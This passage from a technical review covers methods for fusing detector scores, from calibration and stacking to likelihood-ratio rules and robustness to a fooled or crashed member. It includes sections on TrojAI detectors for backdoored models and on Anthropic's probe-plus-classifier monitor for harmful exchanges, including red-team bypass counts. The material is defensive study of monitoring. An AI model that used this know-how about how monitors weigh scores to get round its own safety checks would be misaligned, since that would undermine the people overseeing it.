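Each detector is calibrated on its own. When detector 1 gives 0.25, the image is equally likely to belong to the first or second row, so it is fake 25% of the time. But when the average is 0.25, the image is never fake. Agreement between the detectors is extra evidence that the average does not account for. The logarithmic pool gives the same three values as the average. The product rule gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which is closer to the true frequencies. It still differs from them because these detectors never both give a fake the low score, so they offset each other's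 errors better than independent detectors would.

In this example, averaging still lowers the mean squared error from 0.188 for either detector alone to 0.156, even though the average is uncalibrated. Recalibrating the average, so that 0.25 becomes 0 and 0.75 becomes 1, lowers the error further to 0.125.

Ranjan and Gneiting propose a way to do this, the beta-transformed linear pool:

fused score = B(w₁s₁ + … + w_n s_n)

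B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. When both are 1, the curve is a straight line and the result is the ordinary linear pool. When both are 2, an average of 0.80 becomes 0.90 and an average of 0.25 becomes 0.16. The operator has to estimate α, β and the weights from labelled data. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that the method is less common than the linear pool, perhaps for that reason.

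Recalibrating the average score cannot recover information lost in averaging. For example, the score pairs (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7) both average 0.7, so recalibration must give them the same value. Only a method that uses both individual scores, such as the product rule, can distinguish the pairs.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado express this by splitting a classifier's expected loss into three parts: miscalibration, information lost when the classifier reduces the input to a score, and uncertainty that remains even with the full input. Recalibration can reduce only the first. In their simulation, two models each used one of two related variables, and their average was less well calibrated than either model. In a separate comparison of three scores, recalibration removed nearly all the miscalibration but left the lost information almost unchanged.

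In theory, the best possible recalibration never increases the expected loss, but one fitted on limited data can. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also tested a logistic regression, a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) and two combinations of them, including their average, on German credit records. They measured log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Recalibration improved the logistic regression's log-loss from 0.73 to 0.55, but worsened the random forest's from 0.52 to 0.63 and the average's from 0.52 to 0.75. They attribute such results to distortions that a flexible monotone fit can introduce, such as steps in the curve. An operator should therefore check on separate data that recalibration helped.

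### Logistic regression and stacking

Logistic regression on the members' log-odds calibrates and combines in one step:

fused log-odds = b + w₁ × log-odds₁ + … + w_n × log-odds_n

Fitting the combination means choosing the intercept b and the weights that minimise the log-loss on labelled examples. With one detector, this is the log-odds version of Platt scaling. With several detectors, the possible results include the product rule, the logarithmic pool and the rules between them.

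So the operator no longer has to guess how much the members' evidence overlaps. If calibrated members are conditionally independent, a fit on enough data will give each a weight close to 1. If they are copies of one detector, the weights will sum to about 1. A detector that adds nothing to the others will get a weight near zero, which may be the case for the weak Swin classifier. However, each detector has a single weight for all images, so the formula cannot, for example, give AIDE less weight on heavily compressed images, where it deserves less trust.

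Stacking means training a second model on the members' scores, and this model can be more flexible than a weighted sum. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic algorithm, which trains the members on labelled examples, records their scores for those same examples, and trains the second model on the scores.

Reusing the examples in this way can make the second model rely entirely on a bad member. A member that has memorised its training set has perfect recorded scores, even if it does no better than guessing on anything else. The usual remedy is held-out predictions. The operator splits the examples into, say, five parts, trains the members on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every part has scores from members that did not train on it. The second model trains on those scores, and the operator then retrains the members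 on all the data. With finished detectors such as QUORUM's, the operator only needs labelled images from outside their training sets.

On the German credit records, stacking the two models with a logistic regression gave the same log-loss as averaging them, 0.52, but about half the miscalibration by the measure that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado used.

### The likelihood ratio of the joint scores

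The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, gives the best possible rule for combining scores. Let s₁ to s_n be the members' scores for an image. The rule flags the image when

p(s₁, …, s_n | fake) / p(s₁, …, s_n | genuine) > t

The threshold t sets the false-alarm rate, and no other rule based on the same scores misses fewer fakes at that rate. The lemma does not require the detectors to be calibrated or independent, because the two joint densities describe any miscalibration and dependence. If the scores are conditionally independent, the ratio splits into one factor per detector, which gives the product rule.

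The ratio can capture patterns that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose two detectors nearly always agree on genuine images but often disagree on fakes. Scores of 0.2 and 0.6 may then be a stronger sign of a fake than scores of 0.6 and 0.6, but a sum with positive weights always gives the second pair a higher total.

The densities are hard to estimate. With five scores and ten intervals for each, there are 100,000 possible combinations. A set with 1,000 fakes can fill at most 1% of them, and the estimated density of fakes is zero everywhere else. In practice, operators assume a simple shape for the densities or avoid estimating them by training a classifier on the scores. The classifier estimates the odds that an image is fake. Because these odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, they rank images in the same order as the Neyman–Pearson rule. Logistic regression and stacking both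 approximate that ranking with limited data.

### The Chair–Varshney rule for yes/no decisions

Estimation is much easier when the detectors output only yes or no. Chair and Varshney derived the best rule for this case in 1986, assuming conditional independence. If detector i has miss rate m_i and false-alarm rate f_i, a flag from it adds ln((1 − m_i)/f_i) to the log-odds that the image is fake, and an all-clear adds ln(m_i/(1 − f_i)), which is negative for any useful detector. These terms are added to the prior log-odds, and flagging the image when the total is above zero minimises the number of errors. If a miss is k times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls from zero to −ln k.

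The error rates on the StyleGAN faces give these values for three of QUORUM's scores.

| Detector | A flag adds | An all-clear adds |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, ProGAN version | +4.86 | −2.31 |
| Nonescape | +0.91 | −3.92 |
| Swin classifier | +0.53 | −0.19 |

A detector's flag and its all-clear can differ greatly in strength as evidence. Nonescape's flag is weak evidence because it raises many false alarms, but it rarely misses a fake, so its all-clear is the strongest evidence in the table that an image is genuine.

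The rule can overturn a majority. Suppose half the images are fake, and AIDE flags an image that the other two detectors pass. The total is 4.86 − 3.92 − 0.19 = 0.75, which corresponds to a 68% probability that the image is fake, so the rule flags it. At this base rate, the total always has the same sign as AIDE's contribution, so the other two detectors never change the decision.

If 10% of images are fake, the prior log-odds are −2.20, and the rule flags an image only when both AIDE and Nonescape do. If their errors are independent, this lowers the overall error rate from 1.6% for AIDE alone to 1.3%. If one image in a thousand is fake, even three flags give only a 35% probability that an image is fake, so an operator who minimises the number of errors would never flag anything. To flag any images, the operator would need to count misses as more harmful than false alarms.

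The rule needs only two error rates per detector, which an operator can estimate from a few hundred labelled images if the rates are not tiny. But it ignores each detector's confidence and relies entirely on conditional independence.

### Why equal weights can beat fitted weights

With unlimited data from the same source, weights chosen to minimise the loss cannot do worse than equal weights, because equal weights are one of the options. In practice, equal weights often do better. Wang and colleagues call this the "forecast combination puzzle". In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series, and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall for point forecasts. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1993 finding by Winkler and Poses that simple averages do at least as well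 as more elaborate methods for forecasts of yes/no events, which are closer to what detectors produce.

Part of the explanation is that equal weights are often nearly as good as the best ones, while estimated weights contain errors. Suppose two detectors estimate the same log-odds with independent errors, whose variances are 1 and 1.5. If the first detector has weight w and the second 1 − w, the combined variance is

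w² + 1.5 × (1 − w)²

The variance is lowest at w = 0.6, where it equals 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% higher. A weight other than 0.6 adds 2.5 × (w − 0.6)² to the variance, so a fitted weight with a typical error above 0.1 does worse on average than a fixed weight of 0.5.

If the operator could observe the detectors' errors directly, and these were normally distributed, about 23 examples would reduce the typical error of the weight to 0.1. Labels contain much less information, since they show only whether an image is fake and not what its log-odds should have been. The operator therefore needs many more examples, and the number grows with the number of detectors.

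Fitted weights are less stable when detectors are correlated. If two detectors nearly always report the same log-odds, weights of 3 and −2 fit the data almost as well as 0.5 and 0.5, and chance differences in the sample determine which pair fits best. If conditions later change so that the first detector's log-odds rise by 1 while the second's stay the same, the total rises by 0.5 under equal weights and by 3 under the other pair. A penalty on large weights reduces the risk of such large swings. Weights derived from the covariance of the detectors' errors have the same weakness when the operator has to estimate that covariance.

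Without labelled data, the combination cannot be fitted, and equal weights are the usual default. *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (Masakuna, Utete and Kroon, 2020) describes an alternative that gives more influence to classifiers that agree with the others. The method repeatedly adjusts each classifier's probabilities towards those of similar classifiers until they all match. On seven data sets, it was generally more accurate than the sum, the product and the majority vote.

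The results can't be used as probabilities, as Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, one classifier gives a class a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8, yet the method's final probability is above 0.9999. Rewarding agreement is also risky when some members are near-copies, as QUORUM's three versions of AIDE may be, because they would reinforce one another even when they were wrong.

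### Stacking trojan detectors in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, provides an unusually large test of stacking. Research teams competed in each round by submitting detectors that examine a trained AI model and report the probability that it contains a trojan. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted and can activate with a trigger. The models classified images of traffic signs in rounds 1 to 4 and processed text in rounds 5 to 9.

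Reese and colleagues stacked the submissions that had a log-loss below 0.44 on a round's test models. One stack used LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some weights to exactly zero. The other compressed the scores into fewer variables and applied a support vector machine (SVM). They fitted both stacks to the detectors' scores on the test models and evaluated them on a separate holdout set. The table shows the log-loss on the holdout models, where lower is better.

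| Round | Detectors in the stack | Best single detector | LASSO stack | SVM stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | 13 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

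The LASSO stack beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds, although the difference in round 1 was negligible. The wins in rounds 3, 5 and 7 were large, but some of the losses were too. Giving every model a probability of 0.5, which requires no information about the models, would produce a log-loss of 0.693. The LASSO stack in round 2 and the SVM stack in round 8 did worse than that.

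The comparison is slightly unfair to the stacks, because nobody could have known in advance which detector would do best on the holdout models. An operator would have picked the detector with the best test result. Both stacks beat that detector in five rounds, the same five that LASSO won in the earlier comparison, and lose to it in the other four.

Reese and colleagues conclude that single detectors were more reliable. They suspect that the stacks overfitted, and that strong correlation between the members made this worse. In every round, the scores of at least two members had a correlation above 0.95, and the average pairwise correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Such values are unsurprising because many members were repeat submissions from the same team.

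The evidence that correlation was the cause is weak, however. Reese and colleagues computed the correlations over clean and trojaned models together, so part of the correlation arises because the detectors respond to whether a model is trojaned. The average correlation on the holdout models was also nearly the same in the rounds where LASSO beat the best detector (0.77) as in the others (0.78). The choice of combiner may also have contributed. LASSO minimises squared error and can produce values outside 0 to 1, so it is poorly suited to a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

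A second analysis in the same report supports this suspicion. It combined the detectors of rounds 3 and 6 with random forests, again fitted on the test models. The forests had a holdout log-loss of 0.148 in round 3 and 0.203 in round 6. They beat the best single detector in both rounds, including the one where both earlier stacks had lost to it. Decision trees split on whether a score is above a cut-off, so they depend only on the order of each detector's scores, not their scale. This suited a competition in which some detectors gave only two different values and others gave hundreds.

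The gain also depended on having detectors from several teams. In round 3, forests restricted to one team's detectors had losses of 0.233 to 0.380. A forest with five detectors chosen from all three teams had a loss of 0.149, almost the same as the forest with all 17. In round 6, a forest with four detectors from two teams had a loss of 0.218. These results cover only two rounds, so they do not show that random forests would have avoided the failures in rounds 2, 8 and 9.

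### A probe and a classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, uses a much simpler combination. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for harmful exchanges between a user and Claude, mainly ones about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes its answer. The other is a separate language model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads the text of the exchange.

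The probe scores every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, the separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two log-odds:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe log-odds + 0.45 × classifier log-odds

This is a logarithmic pool with nearly equal weights. In an earlier test, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights for each pair of detectors on the evaluation data, which would normally inflate the result. But for the probe and the classifier, equal weights did almost as well as the tuned ones, so the tuning can explain little of the gain.

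The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to obtain harmful information. Cunningham and colleagues set every detector and combination to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public collection and compared how many harmful answers got through. The probe combined with the classifier let through fewer than either did alone. It also let through fewer than the classifier combined with a second, smaller language model, even though that pair costs more to run.

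One possible reason is that the probe's ranking of these exchanges correlated less with the classifier's than the two language models' rankings did with each other. The probe was trained on much of the same data as the language models, so the difference probably arises because it examines Claude's internal state instead of the text. This is better evidence of complementary errors than the TrojAI correlations, because nearly all the exchanges were attempts to obtain harmful content, so the contrast between harmful and ordinary conversations contributes less to the correlation. However, a correlation between scores does not show how often both detectors miss the same harmful answer.

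Cunningham and colleagues then ran the full system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic had described a year earlier. The combination alone does not explain the improvement, because two intermediate systems without the probe had refusal rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly lower than the final system's.

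The saving in computation is clearer. The final system used about one-fortieth as much computation as running a single large classifier on every exchange, and about one-eighth as much as a two-stage system without the probe. The probe adds very little computation because Claude has already computed its inputs, and the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

The final system's gain in safety is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues counted one serious success in about 198,000 attempts by paid testers to get past it. The two-stage system without the probe had five in 569,000. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 successes on average, so a single success is no evidence of a real difference. The design also limits what the classifier can contribute. If the probe scores a harmful exchange below the threshold, the exchange never reaches the classifier, and their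 scores are never averaged.

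## What one fooled detector does to the combined score

Whether a fused system still gives the right answer when one detector is wrong depends on how far that detector's score can move the combined score and how close the other detectors' scores are to 0 or 1. The hardest case is a deliberately fooled detector, because its wrong score can be extremely close to 0 or 1 and, unlike a missing score, does not alert the operator to the failure.

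### How far one score can move each rule

If the image that three detectors scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 is a fake, its maker might alter it to fool the third detector. The table shows the combined score before any alteration and after each of two alterations, again with a base rate of 0.5.

| Rule | Third score 0.7 | Third score 0.02 | Third score 0.001 | Limit on the third detector's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
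| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 | Its weight, here one third |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.25 | None |
| Product rule | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.03 | None |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | The gap between the other two scores |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Can raise the result but not lower it below 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.001 | Can lower the result but not raise it above 0.8 |

A detector can move the linear pool by no more than its weight, so lowering the third detector's score from 0.02 to 0.001 makes almost no difference. The product rule and the logarithmic pool use log-odds, which have no limit. The same change lowers the third detector's log-odds from −3.9 to −6.9, which takes another 3.0 off the combined log-odds under the product rule and another 1.0 under the logarithmic pool.

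The logarithmic pool looks safer than the product rule here only because its scores are on a different scale. With equal weights, both rules rank images in the same order, so they miss the same fakes when their thresholds are set to give the same false-alarm rate. In this example, both results fall below 0.5 when the third score drops below 1/37, or about 0.027. The first two detectors together give odds of 36 to 1 that the image is fake, and a score of 1/37 gives odds of 36 to 1 that it is real.

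A limited shift can still change the decision. If one of three equally weighted members gives a score of 0, the linear pool cannot exceed 0.67, whatever the other two scores are. If an operator flags only images above 0.7, a score of 0 from any one member is therefore enough to prevent a flag. At a threshold of 0.5, the other two scores must average more than 0.75 for the system to catch the fake, so two scores of 0.7 would not be enough.

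The median is safe only when the other two detectors agree. If they give 0.9 and 0.3, a third score of 0.001 makes the median 0.3, and the system misses the fake. The table below shows the effect on error rates for the three independent detectors from earlier, which each miss 10% of fakes and wrongly flag 1% of genuine images. A "fooled" detector passes every fake, and a "stuck" detector flags every genuine image.

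| Rule | Misses, all working | Misses, one fooled | False alarms, all working | False alarms, one stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any flags (maximum) | 0.1% | 1% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Flag if at least two flag (median) | 2.8% | 19% | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| Flag only if all flag (minimum) | 27.1% | 100% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

With one member fooled, the majority vote misses nearly twice as many fakes as a single working detector would, because both remaining members have to be right. Taking the maximum score misses far fewer, since an evader has to fool every member. But any one member can raise a false alarm, so someone who wants a platform to take down genuine photographs has to fool only one. With the minimum score, fooling one member is enough to get a fake through, but a false alarm requires every member to be wrong.

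With more detectors, the median can tolerate more failures, as long as fewer than half of the scores are wrong. Its robustness therefore depends on how many scores an attacker can change together. In QUORUM, an alteration that fools all three versions of AIDE also controls the median, because those versions supply three of the five scores.

Fitted combinations also differ in whether they limit each member's influence. The Chair–Varshney rule does, because it uses only yes/no decisions. With the error rates on the StyleGAN faces, turning a flag into an all-clear lowers the log-odds by 7.2 for the ProGAN version of AIDE, 4.8 for Nonescape and 0.7 for the Swin classifier. Logistic regression on log-odds has no such limit. Both methods give the most influence to the members that were most informative on the labelled examples. If those examples contain no attacks, the fit doesn't reflect how easy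 each member is to fool.

### The claim that an impostor must fake every trait

QUORUM's detectors all examine the same file, so an alteration aimed at one may also affect the others. Biometric systems offer a cleaner test, because holding up a photograph of someone else's face doesn't change a person's fingerprint. A person claims an identity, and a matcher for each trait scores how similar the person is to a stored sample. The system accepts the claim if the combined score is high enough. An impostor corresponds to a fake image, so accepting an impostor is a miss and rejecting a genuine user is a false alarm.

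Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) recount in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* that researchers long considered systems using several biometric traits inherently more secure, on the intuition that an impostor would have to fake all of them. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues point out in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* that neither theory nor experiments supported this belief.

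Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, tested it with a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher. They created artificial users by pairing faces and fingerprints from two public collections. They fitted the combinations on 40 of these users, tested them on another 60, and averaged the results over ten random pairings. They simulated a perfect fake face by giving each impostor a genuine face sample of the person under attack and the impostor's own fingerprint. The table shows the results at thresholds that let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors.

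| Method | Genuine users rejected | Impostors accepted with a perfect fake face |
|---|---|---|
| Face alone | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Fingerprint alone | 25.2% | 0.06% |
| Weighted sum | 11.6% | 38.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 11.6% | 42.1% |

Adding face matching to fingerprint matching more than halved the share of genuine users that the system rejected. It also raised an impostor's chance of success with a perfect fake face from about 0.1% to roughly 40%. Against this attack, the fused systems were only slightly safer than the face matcher alone, even though the impostor had not faked the fingerprint. Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the test on a NIST collection of scores, faking each trait in turn, and both standard rules were again vulnerable.

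The likelihood ratio did badly even though it is the best possible rule under the Neyman–Pearson lemma. That guarantee holds only for the score distributions used to fit the rule, and none of the impostors in the training data had faked a trait. In those data, a very good face match was strong evidence of a genuine user. Biggio and colleagues report that Johnson, Tan and Schuckers also showed in 2010 that an impostor could get past a fused system by faking only some of its traits, again assuming perfect fakes.

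The damage depends on which trait the impostor fakes. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017, first published in 2014) applied likelihood-ratio fusion to the NIST scores of 517 people. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors. A perfect fake face raised that rate to 10%, and a perfect fake fingerprint raised it to about 70%.

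The fingerprint matcher was the more accurate of the two, which explains the difference. When an impostor fakes the fingerprint, only the weaker face matcher can still detect them. The most accurate detector in a fused system therefore improves it most in normal use, but also weakens it most when fooled.

*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) tested sum, product and Bayesian fusion against simulated fakes and found that the fused systems were generally, though not always, more robust than single matchers. This is compatible with the other results because the benefit of fusion depends on which matcher the operator would otherwise use. In the test by Rodrigues and colleagues, fusion was a little better than relying on the faked trait and far worse than relying on the other one. An operator who cannot predict which trait impostors will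 fake may still prefer fusion, even though fusion does not force impostors to fake both traits.

### How good a fake has to be

Most of these experiments assumed that a fake scores exactly as well as the real trait. Akhtar and colleagues relaxed this assumption with a number they called fake strength. At a strength of 0, fakes score like an ordinary impostor's own trait, and at 1 they score like the genuine trait. Between 0 and 1, the mean and spread of the fake scores change linearly from the impostor values to the genuine values.

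In one of Akhtar and colleagues' four systems, with a threshold that let in 1% of ordinary impostors, more than half of the impostors using a fake fingerprint got in once the fake's strength passed about 0.15. The fingerprint matcher separated genuine users from impostors so well that even a score slightly towards the genuine side was very unusual for an impostor. Fake faces raised the share of impostors let in more gradually, but strong enough ones took it above 10% in every system. These figures come from bell-shaped curves fitted to the scores, and the team had no data on real fakes to check them against.

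Biggio and colleagues later compared the assumption with nine collections of real fakes. The fingerprints were casts in materials such as silicone, gelatin and latex, all made with the cooperation of the person concerned. The faces were printed photographs, photographs on a screen, and wearable masks. The fake scores lay between those of impostors and genuine users, and they rarely matched the genuine ones. Biggio and colleagues modelled each fake score as a mixture:

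fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

Here α varies from one fake to the next, so the model can represent a material that usually fails but occasionally works very well. The table gives the average α for each group of fakes.

| Type of fake | Average α |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints in alginate, and in silicone from a 2009 collection | 0.08 |
| Fingerprints in gelatin | 0.23 |
| Fingerprints in latex, and in silicone from a 2011 collection | 0.40 |
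| Masks, and photographs taken without the person's cooperation | 0.38 |
| Printed photographs taken with cooperation | 0.78 |
| A second set of photographs taken with cooperation | 0.91 |

The worst-case assumption was therefore much too pessimistic for fingerprints but nearly right for good photographs of faces. Biggio and colleagues also found that α depended mainly on how the fake was made, and hardly at all on the sensor or matcher, so an operator can use these values of α to simulate attacks on a new system without making any fakes.

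Biggio and colleagues combined a fingerprint matcher and a face matcher by likelihood ratio and set the threshold to reject 2% of genuine users. The system accepted almost no ordinary impostors, but it still accepted 38% of impostors who used actual fake fingerprints, taken from a 2015 competition and not used to build the model.

### Clipping and trimming

The simplest repair for the product rule and the logarithmic pool is clipping, which replaces any score outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. If the operator clips scores to between 0.05 and 0.95, the fooled detector's 0.001 in the running example becomes 0.05. The product rule then gives 0.65 instead of 0.03, and the logarithmic pool gives 0.55 instead of 0.25, so both catch the fake at a threshold of 0.5.

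But clipping also discards justified confidence. Suppose a genuine image gets scores of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.6 from calibrated, independent detectors. The product rule correctly gives a 0.2% probability that the image is fake. After clipping, the rule gives 11%.

Clipping also needs an adjustment for the base rate. On a platform where one image in a thousand is fake, a calibrated score of 0.001 is ordinary, and raising it to 0.05 would make nearly every genuine image look suspicious. The operator should instead clip the likelihood ratio, which doesn't include the base rate. The range from 0.05 to 0.95 corresponds to ratios between 1/19 and 19, so three detectors can multiply the odds by at most 19³, or 6,859. On this platform, that limits the combined probability to 87%, so an operator who removes only images above 95% would remove none.

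A related precaution is to limit the weights. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, describe this as an obvious way to make a classifier robust, and cite spam-filtering methods that spread weight over many features so that an attacker gains little by changing a few. For a set of detectors, this means moving the fitted weights closer to equal, which loses some accuracy if one detector is much better than the rest.

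Trimming removes scores that are far from the others. In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016) take the median and then average only the scores within a chosen distance of it. The operator can set this distance anywhere from very small, which gives the median, to very large, which gives the ordinary mean. With a distance of 0.3, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.001 give 0.85, because trimming removes the third score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give their ordinary mean of 0.80, because trimming keeps all three.

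Wild and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of numbers. Each fingerprint or face has a similarity score and a liveness score, which estimates whether the sample came from a living person. They plot each pair as a point and find the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. They discard the points far from it, average the rest, and use a fitted model such as logistic regression to turn the result into a decision. A fake with a high similarity score but a low liveness score can stand out in this plot even if it would not stand out by its similarity score alone.

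Trimming helps only when the detector that disagrees with the others is wrong. Suppose a new generator produces a fake that only one detector recognises, and the scores are 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1. Trimming discards the one correct score and gives 0.1, whereas the mean, 0.38, would at least rank the image as more suspicious. With only two detectors, trimming cannot help, because both scores are equally far from their midpoint. Relying on the median can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With the linear classifiers of van Breukelen and colleagues, for example, the product rule gave better results.

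### Allowing for a fooled member in the likelihood

Clipping and trimming both need a cut-off that the operator has to choose. A third repair derives the limit from an estimate of how often attacks succeed. Suppose that for a fraction r of fakes, the maker has managed to fool a given detector, and that its scores for those fakes look just like its scores for genuine images. Among those fakes, the score is no evidence either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Averaging over both kinds of fake gives

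adjusted ratio = (1 − r) × original ratio + r

The adjusted ratio cannot fall below r, however low the detector's score is. If r is 5%, one detector can divide the odds that an image is fake by at most 20. The adjustment barely changes high ratios, so a detector can still raise those odds almost as much as before.

In the running example, the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.001. If each detector is independently fooled on a fraction r of fakes, the product rule gives a combined score of 0.63 when r is 5%. When r is 1%, it gives 0.28 and still misses the fake. Setting r too low corrects too little for a fooled detector, while setting it too high makes the system ignore correct low scores.

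Rodrigues and colleagues built this idea into their likelihood ratio for faces and fingerprints. They assumed that 1% of impostors try to fake something, and that this 1% are equally likely to try the face, the fingerprint or both. They also assumed that attempts to fake the face succeed 70% of the time and attempts to fake the fingerprint 30% of the time. Under these assumptions, about 0.4% of impostors successfully fake the face but not the fingerprint. Even a perfect face match can therefore multiply the evidence from the fingerprint by no more than about 250.

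The second repair is a fuzzy-logic rule, which combines hand-written statements about whether each score is high, each sample is clear and each trait is hard to fake. For example, if only the easily faked trait matches, the rule favours rejection. The table compares both repairs with the ordinary likelihood ratio at two thresholds.

| Ordinary impostors accepted | Rule | Genuine users rejected | Impostors accepted with a perfect fake face |
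|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Likelihood ratio | 11.6% | 42.1% |
| 0.1% | With spoofing term | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | Fuzzy rule | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| 1% | Likelihood ratio | 4.9% | 69.4% |
| 1% | With spoofing term | 7.0% | 52.3% |
| 1% | Fuzzy rule | 8.5% | 24.4% |

At the stricter threshold, the spoofing term cut successful attacks by 90% but increased rejections of genuine users by about half. At the looser threshold, it achieved much less. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when there are no attacks. Rodrigues and colleagues note that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule designed with attacks in mind can then beat the ordinary likelihood ratio. They set the success rates by hand from general knowledge, and they concede that the security of a biometric trait is very hard to measure.

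Biggio and colleagues tested several rules, with and without repairs, on real fakes. They set every rule to reject 2% of genuine users, and designed the repaired rules for a setting where half of all impostors fake exactly one trait. Two of the repaired rules, a likelihood ratio and a support vector machine (SVM), used the model of realistic fakes described above. The table shows the share of impostors that each rule let in.

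| Rule | No fakes | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product of similarity scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Minimum similarity score | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Likelihood ratio, assuming perfect fakes | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Likelihood ratio, assuming realistic fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% |
| SVM, assuming realistic fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

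The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 28 percentage points for fake fingerprints, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, the repair that assumed perfect fakes shows no sign of having helped, since on average it let in more impostors than the ordinary likelihood ratio in all three columns. The version that assumed realistic fakes did better against fake fingerprints, which suggests that the benefit of a spoofing term depends on how accurately it models the attack.

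The minimum did worst overall, although it accepts a person only if both traits match well. A high score here means "genuine", so the minimum corresponds to the maximum rule for image detectors, which flags an image if any detector does. The minimum rejects many genuine users, so the operator has to lower its threshold a long way to keep those rejections at 2%. An impostor with a good fake fingerprint can then get in with a poor face match. The maximum's advantage in the earlier table came from holding each detector's threshold fixed and accepting more false alarms, and it can disappear at an equal false-alarm rate.

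The product rule had the lowest average over the two attacks, without any repair. It multiplies similarity scores between 0 and 1, so even a perfect fake contributes a factor of at most 1 and can't raise the combined score above that of the member that still works. If that member gives the impostor's own trait a score near 0, the product is also near 0. Biggio and colleagues warn that untrained rules like this one do well only when the scores happen to have a suitable distribution.

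## Detectors that break or return no score

A detector can fail without being attacked, for example because the file is corrupt, the scan times out, or a software fault spoils the calculation. The fusion rule then has fewer scores than its designers planned for, and its result depends on what the system records in place of the missing score.

Three outcomes are easy to confuse. A score near 0 is strong evidence that an image is genuine. A score equal to the base rate means the detector examined the image and found no evidence either way. A missing score means the detector did not finish examining the image. The table shows how each outcome affects the running example, where the other two detectors give 0.9 and 0.8 and the base rate is 0.5. The last row shows a crash that the software records as 0.0.

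| Third detector | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "genuine", 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Uninformative, 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| No score, left out | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Crash recorded as 0.0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

Under the product rule, an uninformative score gives the same result as no score, because neither adds evidence. The two pools are averages, so a score of 0.5 pulls the result towards the middle. With either pool, an operator should leave the broken detector out and share its weight among the others. Recording a crash as 0.0 counts it as evidence for "genuine", and under the product rule and the logarithmic pool that one score decides the result.

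VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through dozens of antivirus engines, has separate result codes for "harmless", a failure, a timeout and an unsupported file type. But its "undetected" code is ambiguous. The developer documentation defines it as the engine having no opinion, while the *Reports* page defines it as the engine not detecting the file as malicious. A fusion rule should ignore the result under the first definition but count it as a benign verdict under the second.

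### Crashes that looked like scores

Every detector in QUORUM originally wrongly returned 0.0 when it could not decode an image. The same code produced the training data for QUORUM's stacker, the second model that combines the five scores. Singh and colleagues later changed the detectors to return NaN ("not a number"), which marks the score as missing.

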